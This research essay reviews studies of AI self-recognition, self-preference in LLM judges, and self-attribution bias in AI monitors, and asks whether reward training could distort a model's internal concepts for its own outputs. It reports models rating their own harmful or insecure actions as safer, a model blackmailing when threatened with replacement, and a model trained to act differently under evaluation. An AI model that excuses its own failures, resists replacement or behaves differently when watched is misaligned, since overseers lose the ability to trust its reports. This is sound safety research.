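A model might also pick out its own text by style. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave models pairs of news summaries and asked which one they had written. GPT-4 chose correctly 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on 500 examples of this task raised their accuracy above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with accuracy.

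This is the best-known evidence that recognition causes preference, but it isn't conclusive. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths or vowel counts of summaries, and these models' recognition and preference scores fell on the same line. That would make sense if recognition drives preference regardless of what changes recognition. But both scores measure how confidently a model chooses between two texts, so any training that makes a model more decisive might raise both. Panickssery and colleagues point out that the correlation doesn't prove causation.

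Results since then look contradictory. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and their accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. Most rarely claimed any text as their own. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write short German chat messages and later asked each model whether the messages came from a human or an AI. GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-written, and Claude at most 14%.

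Yet G. found that Llama-3.1-70B claimed its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and human ones with a probability near zero. When he had the model write in character, it claimed the summaries it wrote as a librarian with a probability of 0.89 and those it wrote as a pirate with a probability of 0.05. It claimed the raw predictor's summaries about as readily as its own. So Llama seems to recognise the style of the Assistant, the default character that post-training gives a chat model, more than its own authorship.

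Much of the conflict disappears if we separate a model's answers from the information in its activations. Laubrock trained probes on six families of open models and could tell human from AI text well, but the models' own answers to the same question reflected little of that information. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) likewise used activations to separate models' own summaries from human ones, and this worked better than perplexity. The objection needs only the internal information, because reward training can exploit a difference in the activations whether or not the model reports it when asked.

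In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) trimmed all texts to the same length. The model could then hardly tell its own writing from other chat models', though it could still tell it from people's. A distortion that depended on the model recognising its own writing would therefore also affect other chatbots' answers but leave most human writing unaffected, so it would add little to prediction loss.

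The signal also depends on model size. G. and Lindsey found essentially no drop in entropy on a model's own text at about 2 billion parameters, and a drop of 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural) at about 70 billion. The probe in Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment survived training in a model of 1 billion parameters, where this signal would probably be very weak, so that result is poor evidence about larger models.

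### Text that someone else put in the model's turn

A passage's position and style normally point to the same author, but researchers can separate these cues by inserting text the model didn't write into the assistant's turn. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text that argued for the option the model normally rejects. When asked whether all of the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged untouched text. Prompts designed to elicit more of this ability raised the rate to 95% for text inserted into the model's reasoning.

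Unless a prompt pushes it to look harder, even a strong model accepts most of what it finds in its own turn. Claude was more likely to flag text as foreign when the style didn't match its own. When the text conflicted with its preferences, Claude was more likely to return to its usual answer, often without flagging anything. In longer agent tasks, models' answers about whether work was their own also depended on hidden formatting, and some models claimed successful work more readily than failed work. If the internal signal has the same bias, it is weakest on the model's failures, where a lenient verdict would do the most damage. This would count slightly against the objection.

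Another possible signal is the model's memory of what it was about to write. Llama often settles on a topic before the first word of its answer. G. and Lindsey asked it to think of a food, let it answer freely, and then overwrote its stored activations for the request with those for a request to describe haggis. Llama then reported that someone had inserted the beginning of its answer, although nobody had. They could produce this false report in all eight subject areas they tried. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check of earlier intentions against the text produced.

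A signal based on intentions would carry over very little to other people's text, since a model has no stored intention for a stranger's forum post. But Llama made the comparison only when it was about to report on its answer. G. and Lindsey also found that this comparison uses different activations from those behind the drop in entropy. The experiment gives no reason to think that the comparison runs when a model judges whether its answer is harmful.

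### From the signal to the verdict

An authorship signal can change a concept only if the network connects the two. Ackerman and Panickssery provide the clearest evidence that an authorship direction can affect later judgements. Shown one text at a time, Llama-3-8B-Instruct told its own writing from a human's with only 57% to 66% accuracy on three sets of texts, and could not do so reliably on a fourth. Using cases the model had answered correctly, they computed a direction that points from human text to the model's own, much as Zhao and colleagues did for harmfulness. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting this direction in its middle layers. Adding it made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them.

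They also steered only the activations for the text, not those for the answer, and this still changed whether the model later claimed to have written the text. So a mark of authorship that the network attaches while reading can affect a later judgement, which is the kind of influence the objection requires. But this judgement was about authorship, and an effect on the concept of harm would need separate evidence.

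*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) gets closer because it changed a judge's preference between summaries by steering the judge's activations. The steering direction came from comparing cases where the judge had unfairly preferred its own summary with cases where it had judged fairly. A fairly simple change in activations can therefore make a model more or less favourable to its own work. But because the direction was based on bias rather than authorship, the experiment doesn't establish that an authorship signal produces the bias.

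Laubrock's training experiment suggests that training can build such a path with little data. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data improved its answers about who wrote newspaper and textbook passages, but turned its answers about the chat messages the wrong way round. Probe results on the activations for the texts themselves changed little, so the training changed how the model turned information it already had into an answer. Reward training usually involves far more than 2,000 examples.

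### One representation for self and others, or two

The objection is seriously weakened if a model uses the same representation of a concept for itself and for everyone else, and training cannot change it in one case without changing it in the other. Some of the most direct evidence on this comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which they set each speaker's emotion independently. For each of 171 emotions, they computed separate directions for the human's emotion and the assistant's, each measured during the human's turns and during the assistant's turns.

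The direction for the assistant's emotion in its own turn was very similar to the direction for the human's emotion in the human's turn. But the directions for the current speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's emotion. A model can therefore hold two almost independent representations of fear, so changing one need not affect the other.

The division isn't specific to the model, so it supports the objection less than it might seem to. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The speaker's directions also resembled those they had computed from third-person stories. If a concept of harm worked like this, distorting the speaker's version would affect how the model reads novels and interviews, and prediction loss would penalise the distortion.

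Steering gave a similar result for conduct. In a test where an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering it along the direction for desperation, which Sofroniew and colleagues had computed from stories about fictional people, made blackmail substantially more common. Earlier, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found a feature that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text. Strengthening that feature made the model's own answers misaligned.

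Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, generalise from results like these. On their account, a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The model then uses largely the same internal features for the Assistant as for human and fictional characters. They caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, shared features are overrepresented among those we know about.

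Other results suggest that the sharing is incomplete. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that four characters played by a model kept a substantial core of features associated with the Assistant, so a model brings something of its default character into its other roles. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave a questionnaire on moral values to models fine-tuned to write insecure code, and to the original models while they played eight toxic characters. None of the characters reproduced the fine-tuned models' answers. Training seems to be able to change a model's own conduct in ways that don't match any obvious character it might be imitating.

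The best evidence of separate representations comes from G. and Lindsey, though it concerns a much simpler property than harm. They gave Llama conversations in the same chat format, with the assistant's turns written either by Llama or by a small model from another company. The activation directions that tracked entropy and how surprising each word was were nearly orthogonal in the two cases. So Llama encodes the same quantity differently depending on whether the text is its own. But steering along most of these directions barely changed Llama's entropy, so Llama may make little use of the difference.

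Even a completely shared representation would mainly protect the concept itself from damage, and would do much less to prevent a change in when the concept applies. In the linear case, the model could use a single direction for harm in everyone's outputs, including its own, but different things could activate that direction when the output is its own. Something similar already happens without any training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa, while generic information mostly stays the same. This effect depends on the content of the conversation and not on authorship, but it means that a shared direction can classify the same information differently in one context alone.

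### Leakage into other text

If training on one kind of text usually changes how a model processes everything else, a self-only distortion would be hard to produce. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked at 33 models that researchers had each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as teaching false facts about baking cakes or giving risky financial advice. These came from seven original models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original over the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of 10,000 unrelated texts, and averaged the difference in activations at each position:

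δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

The differences showed what the fine-tuning was about. When the researchers translated the difference δ for a cake-baking model into words, they got terms such as "culinary". When they steered the model with δ, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cakes. They then gave results like these to an AI agent that could also ask the models five questions, and it identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without these results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

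The traces also did the kind of harm to performance that the capability-entanglement argument relies on. When Minder and colleagues removed them, two of the three models tested got better at predicting unrelated text. For the third, the test couldn't separate the effect of the trace from the general disruption of swapping activations.

But a model can carry a trace of its training subject without making mistaken verdicts. A model whose activations lean towards cakes on every web page may still judge a stranger's cake recipe correctly, so δ doesn't measure the leakage in the toy model. The traces also seem to come from training sets in which every example shares a theme, and broad chat training left little or no trace. A reward for low harm scores falls somewhere in between, since users ask about many subjects but the reward always puts the same pressure on the concept.

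Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakens the capability-entanglement argument. One ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples was enough to shrink the traces substantially, and with two ordinary texts for every example, steering with δ had almost no effect. The false facts also weakened in one of the three models, but much less in the other two. So the ordinary text removed most of the spread and left much of the trained change in place. This fits the earlier suspicion that prediction loss may push training towards distortions that spread less. If so, mixing removes some of the protection it adds.

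Behaviour can also spread a long way. Marks and colleagues recount that models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm humans, which has no obvious connection with programming. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. But all of this behaviour was in the assistant's turn, so it spread from one subject to another only within the model's own outputs. That tells us little about whether a change spreads to the model's judgement of other people's text.

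Models can also learn to confine a behaviour to quite subtle contexts. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added them when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated. Authorship is much easier to detect than evaluation, at least from the text's position.

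The public checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, give a closer comparison, because G. and Lindsey could track the drop in entropy on the model's own text through each stage of training. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the drop appeared only in the assistant's turn. After training on preferences between pairs of answers, it also appeared in the user's turn and in unformatted text, and reward training on checkable problems made it larger. Although the effect spread beyond the assistant's turn, it still depended on the model having written the text, and the gap between the model's own text and other models' text widened. If a model's concept of harm became distorted in the same way, the model would misjudge its own old answers wherever someone pasted them, but would still score a recipe written by someone else accurately.

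## What happens when models judge their own outputs

Ordinary language models may already judge their own outputs too favorably, even when they aren't rewarded for it. Researchers have studied this closely because developers use language models to grade benchmark answers, score outputs for reward training, and review agents' code, and the model is often judging its own output.

### Innocent reasons to prefer one's own answer

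The simplest test compares the scores a model gives its own answers with those it gives other models' answers. Higher scores for its own answers don't prove bias, because those answers may be better. Panickssery and colleagues therefore count a preference as self-preference only where human annotators judge the texts equally good.

Another innocent explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the judge and the writer are the same model and so have the same gaps in their knowledge. A model that wrongly believes a drug is safe in pregnancy will say so in its answer and miss the error when it judges that answer. But it would also miss the error in someone else's answer, so this is a general error, not a distortion specific to how the model judges its own work.

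In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) accounted for differences in quality by using tasks with checkable answers. Eleven open models solved mathematics problems, answered factual questions and wrote short programs. Each model then compared its own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, the researchers could tell whether the model had preferred it.

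When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest judge from the Chinese company Alibaba, preferred its own answer to one of these mathematics problems, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Both results are possible because the model was seldom wrong. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answers more often.

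Either strong bias or shared mistakes could produce the 86%. These judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and a model that made an error in solving a problem may well make the same error when checking it. When Chen and colleagues let the judges reason before the verdict, the undeserved preference fell considerably, and it fell proportionally more in mathematics and programming than on factual questions. That fits the shared-mistake explanation, since reasoning can expose an error in a calculation but seldom supplies a missing fact.

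Most questions that people put to a chatbot have no answer key. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three other models as a gold judgement. Their DBG score is

DBG = w(judge) − w(gold)

where w(judge) is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer, and w(gold) is the share in which the gold judgement prefers that answer. For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of comparisons, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers in only 50.0%. Qwen seems slightly biased until one sees that the gold judgement preferred its answers in 54.5%. Its DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, so if anything it was a little hard on itself. Human annotators agreed with the gold judgement on 74 of 100 comparisons in a separate check.

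The DBG score can make a weak judge look biased towards its own answers when it is only judging at random. Against the same Llama model, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points, while one with 14 billion scored only 2.1. If the gold judgement preferred a tiny model's answers 5% of the time, and that model judged by tossing a coin, it would choose its own answers half the time and score 45 points (50 minus 5) without favouring either side.

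A judge may also be generous to everybody. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated general leniency from self-preference with a regression. Leaving out a term for the aspect of quality being scored, it is

judge's score = a + b·S + γ·own + λ·family + error

S is the average human rating of the answer, a is the judge's general leniency, and b measures how closely the judge's scores follow human ratings. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, while "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. γ is the judge's self-preference. In the researchers' example, with a = 0, b = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, an answer that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.65 from the judge if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

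They applied this method to 5,364 answers from nine models, each rated by three people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. The human ratings were noisy, though, with an average agreement coefficient of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the ratings miss real differences in quality, the regression can't correct for them, and a strong model that rightly gives itself high marks will look biased. This could explain part of the pattern, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models tested and Llama 3 8B was one of the smaller ones.

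### Comparing equally wrong answers

Random voting can also affect tests that have an answer key, because a judge that can't solve a question may vote almost at random on it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model, and asked the judge to choose again. If the judge votes for the substitute as readily as for its own answer, the votes for its own answer aren't evidence of favouritism.

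They applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the judge's difficulty with the question accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In the news-summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, the preference reversed. Among summaries that a stronger judge considered inferior, GPT-4 gave its own 18 to 23 percentage points less of the vote than it gave other models'.

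Models vary widely around the average. On mathematics problems that it had got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answer 54% of the vote and another model's wrong answer about 34%, an excess of 20 points, although this result comes from only 20 problems. On factual questions, the excess was 19 points for the same model and 23 for Llama-3.3-70B, while several smaller models had none. The remaining self-preference is therefore mainly in larger models, which developers are also most likely to use.

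Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge's own. This tests the objection, because a judge that merely shares the writer's false belief should accept both answers equally. The results were similar to those of the main analysis, though less precise. Some self-preference therefore seems to remain after allowing for shared mistakes, but much less than in the raw figures.

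### Measurements on newer models

Studies in 2026 extended these measurements to newer models, and their results disagree considerably. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* had twelve models mark outputs against yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. When an output had failed a criterion, judges could be over 50% more likely to mark it as passing if the output was their own. The worst case was GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where each criterion was a test that the code had to pass. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models.

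The twentyfold ratio is less alarming than it sounds. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so it hardly ever passed another model's failing program, and even a modest rate of passing its own gives a huge ratio. On IFEval, where the criteria are simple instructions such as using no commas, its ratio was 1.5, with a margin of error wide enough to include no bias. Only two of the twelve judges had a clear bias on that test. Finding a comma takes no special knowledge, but to see that its own program will fail, GPT-5 has to notice the flaw it overlooked when writing it. The twentyfold ratio is therefore probably largely due to GPT-5 making the same mistakes as a judge that it made as a programmer.

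Models' leniency toward their own outputs still distorts practical results. On HealthBench, which grades medical chat answers on more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of nearly equal quality. Two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers of 20 models to 100 requests, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. They measured how often each model chose its own answer regardless of the order in which the two appeared. They then subtracted the rate at which it chose a given answer when other models had written both.

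Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, favoured itself most (+0.307), choosing its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others most (−0.229), choosing its own answer 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. So models don't seem to favour themselves as a general rule. However, the baseline never includes the judge's own answers, so it can't remove a preference for them that every other judge shares. If most models like LongCat's style, LongCat will seem to favour itself on this measure even if it likes that style no more than the others do.

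One way around this is to have different models judge the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that practising physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the seven other judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers in this way, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

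Every judge ranked the same answers, so neither the quality of the answers nor a shared liking for one model's style can explain the difference. But the difference could still come from beliefs that affect both a model's answers and its rankings. If a model considers a certain drug the best first treatment, it will recommend that drug and also give high ranks to answers that recommend it, whoever wrote them. Models can easily disagree in this way on clinical questions.

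Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found little sign that models prefer their own text, in a setting with less room for such a preference. He reanalysed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five older models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. All five favoured model-written text, and each chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. After adjusting for how much the judges as a group liked each writer's text and how much each judge liked model-written text in general, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more.

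The two descriptions drew on the same facts, so the judge had few beliefs to agree or disagree with. Żatuchin contrasts this with an older experiment in which models preferred their own passages answering a question by about 15 percentage points. Such a passage restates what the model already believes, so we can't tell whether the model favors its own writing or agrees with the content. Agreement could also explain why the medical judges preferred their own answers so consistently. If so, much of the literature on self-preference only weakly supports the objection, because a mistaken belief about a drug affects how a model judges anyone's advice, not just its own.

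### The same action under two apparent authors

A cleaner test has the same model judge the same action, and changes only whether the action appears to be the model's own. Differences in quality and shared mistakes then can't explain a change in the rating. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Self-Attribution Bias* because AI agents increasingly monitor themselves, for instance by reviewing their own code before anyone merges it. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to judge the same action as more correct or less risky when it is presented as the model's own.

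They asked for ratings in three formats:

- In a fresh context, the user's turn of a new conversation contains the action, and the user asks for a rating, usually without saying who produced it.
- In the previous-turn format, the action is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it within a single response.

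The researchers varied the action's true origin separately from its position in the conversation, so they could place another model's code in the assistant's turn or show a model its own code as though a user had supplied it. An action is on-policy if the judging model produced it and off-policy if it came from another model or a person.

The tests covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5. In one set, the models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems and rated the patches' correctness. In another, hidden instructions led the models to write insecure patches, and the models rated the risk and decided whether to approve the patch. Other tests used 200 computer-use scenarios, many involving scam emails, and a simulated office in which an AI assistant threatened with replacement could leak confidential documents.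 Simpler tests used multiple-choice questions and moral dilemmas.

The patches give the clearest result, because the software's own tests determine which ones work. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

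AUROC for a model's own patches was 0.99 in a fresh context, but fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The chance of ranking such a pair wrongly rose from about 1 in 100 to about 8 in 100 and 11 in 100, respectively. When the patches came from another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats that present the work as the judge's own. The format alone therefore can't explain the decline, and a developer who tested a monitor only on other models' code would miss the decline.

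AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. If a model added one point to the rating of every patch it had written, neither the order nor AUROC would change, apart from ties at the top of the scale. The decline in AUROC means the extra leniency was uneven, and Khullar and colleagues found that it was greater for incorrect patches than for correct ones. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because a patch that already has a high rating can't gain much. But the finding weakens an earlier reply to the objection, which was that models tend to claim successful work as their own more readily than failed work. Whatever signal these models use, it was strong enough in their failed work to change their ratings.

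The security tests included only patches in which the model had followed the hidden instruction and written a vulnerability. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. Authorship might not be the whole reason, because in the same-turn format the model has also just read the misleading instruction, which may still mislead it when it rates the patch.

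The largest changes came in the simulated office. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak was its own. Changes this extreme were uncommon, but those in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. In the computer-use tests, the researchers left out cases in which the model denied having taken the harmful action or substituted a safer one, so those figures cover only cases in which the model went along with the premise.

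The computer-use scenarios contained only actions that the judging model hadn't produced, yet some models still rated them as less risky when they appeared in the assistant's turn. An action's position in the conversation was therefore sometimes enough to produce the bias. In the multiple-choice and essay tests, most of which also used text the judging model hadn't written, the bias was weaker and varied more between models. Every model showed the bias in at least one setting, but some didn't show it in all of them.

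More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent effect when they varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its code. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning did reduce undeserved self-preference in mathematics, where it lets a judge redo a calculation and correct a shared mistake. In the security tests, the models could already recognise the risk in a fresh context, so there was less for them to discover by reasoning more. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, particularly in Qwen models, and the study of yes-or-no criteria found no benefit from more reasoning on IFEval.

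The pattern for the patches closely resembles the painkiller example. A model judges its own faulty patch too leniently in the conversation where it wrote the patch, but accurately when a user pastes it into a new one. It judges another model's patch accurately in either place. If a concept changed in this way, the change would barely affect how the model judged other people's text, or even its own text when a user presented it. The combination of position and authorship seems to matter more than either alone, which makes the trigger narrower than the single authorship signal in the linear case.

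### When the judge is told who the author is

The same study by Khullar and colleagues suggests that simply telling a model who wrote something has little effect. When they presented insecure patches in the fresh-context format and attributed them to the model itself or to another model, a given judge's average ratings typically stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale. Ratings shifted much more when the model rated a patch it had actually written earlier in the conversation.

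*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, from August 2026, seems at first to find that models don't favour their own work. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and later rated the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models wrote no new text, so a judge couldn't recognise its own style. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, most gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference vanished (+0.003 points on a scale from 1 to 7) after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges whose ratings hardly varied (at least 81% of each one's ratings fell on two neighbouring scores).

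They then matched selections that a judge had rated about equally, and described each one in some runs as the judge's own and in others as another language model's. Half of these labels were false. The average scores followed the label and ignored the truth:

| Who made the selection | Described as the judge's own | Described as another model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

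The label's effect of about 0.43 points came from both raising and lowering scores. Compared with its unlabelled scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored selections described as its own 0.30 higher and those described as another model's 0.34 lower. Six of the ten judges followed this pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for selections described as its own, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both. Averaged over all ten judges, the self label added about 0.15 points and the other label subtracted about 0.28. So roughly two thirds of the difference came from harshness towards others, which is not the distortion the objection describes.

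The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A difference of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and 0.5 points on a 10-point scale is about 5%. Khullar and colleagues call the effect weak because they compare it with the much larger shift when the model rates work it did earlier in the conversation. The August study collected thousands of ratings to detect the label's effect and had no larger effect to compare it with.

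The material being judged probably matters too. A label has more room to sway a judgment about the originality of a set of story elements, which is largely a matter of opinion, than one about whether a program contains a vulnerability, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. When the August study repeated its test with research proposals, the label shifted overall scores by only 0.20 points on a 1-to-10 scale. It also lowered feasibility scores, so being described as the judge's own work doesn't help a proposal on every criterion.

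When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 positions. A model's name carries a reputation, and seeing it may also make a test of impartiality easier to recognise. Either could offset a model's preference for its own answers, but this is speculation.

The effect of conversation structure matters more to the objection than the effect of labels, because a model in reward training usually isn't told that it wrote the answer. Its own text appears in its own turn, the combination that produced the largest shifts in the tests by Khullar and colleagues.

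### From written verdicts to concepts

All of these results concern the verdicts a model writes when asked, whereas a reward taken from a concept would read the model's activations. Laubrock's probes detected information about authorship that the models' answers hardly reflected, and the same could be true of harm. When Claude Opus 4 rates its own leak at 0, its representation of harm may be as active as ever, in which case a probe would still detect the harm. If the representation has become less active, the probe would miss the harm too, as the objection predicts. Khullar and colleagues compared only written ratings, so their results fit either possibility.

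It is also unclear where the leniency comes from. The models in these studies are not known to have been trained on readouts of their concepts, so the results are not evidence that rewards based on such readouts cause leniency. Some self-preference seems to exist even before post-training. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the base model of Llama-3.1-8B had a DBG score of 25.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the post-trained version. But base models are often poor judges, and a poor judge gets a high DBG score even if it chooses at random.

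Prediction training could plausibly teach a model to be lenient toward its own outputs. People who have just given advice usually defend it, so a model that predicts human writing well may learn that authors tend to judge their own work favourably. But this would also lead a model to defend whatever appears in its turn, and in the code tests it mostly didn't defend other models' patches placed there. Ordinary reward training is another possible source of leniency, since it also acts on a model's own outputs, but none of these experiments compared models with and without it.

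The experiments are also simpler than the work agents now do. Khullar and colleagues didn't test long tasks with many turns, or cases where an agent continues from a summary of its earlier work. In both situations, the model has weaker evidence that an old action was its own, so the bias might shrink.

In the models that Khullar and colleagues tested, information about who wrote an output already seems to affect ratings of its correctness and risk, although nobody deliberately trained the models to do this. If that information also affects the models' internal concepts, a reward for low harm scores would only have to strengthen an existing effect.

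## How reward training acts on the model's own outputs

A reward for low harm scores acts only on text that the model has just written, so the objection's third premise is true almost by definition. But training on this reward could change either which answers the model writes or how it scores the same answer. Only a change in scoring would distort a concept, and standard training methods aren't designed to produce that change.

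### The two terms of the gradient

Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes the answer y to some prompt, and let R_θ(y) be the reward for that answer. The reward has the subscript θ because a live readout takes its score from the same weights that wrote the answer. Training tries to raise the expected reward, summed over all possible answers:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) R_θ(y)

The gradient ∇J(θ) gives the rate at which the expected reward rises as each weight increases. Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule splits the gradient into two sums:

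∇J(θ) = Σ R_θ(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) ∇R_θ(y)

No computer could add up every possible answer. But ∇π_θ(y) equals π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y), so both sums are averages over answers that the model actually writes:

∇J(θ) = E[R_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇R_θ(y)]

We call the left-hand average the selection term because it makes well-scored answers more likely. The right-hand average is the scoring term, which keeps the answers as they are and changes the weights so that those answers score better. If the model gives dangerous advice about a painkiller and the readout catches it, the selection term makes such advice rarer, while the scoring term makes the readout score the same advice as harmless.

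Standard methods compute only the selection term. Researchers developed them for problems such as games, where the reward comes from outside the model and the scoring term is zero. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives their usual form, which multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the reward. In language models, the score enters this formula as a plain number, even if a readout computed it from the model's own activations. These methods therefore omit the scoring term unless developers differentiate through the readout, an approach that *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* expects to fail. If the readout is frozen, the scoring term is zero anyway.

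On-policy training has to average over answers from the current model, because answers from an earlier version would bias the estimate. So it keeps acting on the model's newest outputs, which prediction loss hardly covers.

The linear case shows how much leaving out the scoring term matters. In this case, the network subtracts k·a from the harm component of its activations, where a is the strength of the authorship signal. Suppose k affects only the readout. A larger k then improves the score of every answer the model writes, so the scoring term would raise k at every step. Standard training keeps only the selection term, which depends on how k affects the model's words. Since k has no effect on them, standard training leaves k unchanged, even though a KL penalty couldn't detect a shift in k.

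If k also affects the model's words, training can change k. For example, a model that judges its own advice more leniently might leave out warnings. The selection term would then raise or lower k, depending on whether answers without warnings earn more reward.

The toy model of the trade-off therefore overstates the pressure from ordinary reward training. It assumes that each unit of distortion brings a gain g because the same answers receive better scores, but only the scoring term responds to that gain. The toy model fits training in which developers differentiate through the readout better than training in which the readout's score enters as a number.

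Training on the selection term alone can still teach the model answers that the readout already misjudges. If a harm probe gives low scores to anything in a calm clinical tone, dangerous advice in that tone will become more common. The concept hasn't changed, and a stranger's post in the same tone would get the same undeserved score. This is an ordinary fault in the readout rather than a self-only distortion, unless the readout's mistakes depend on who wrote the text.

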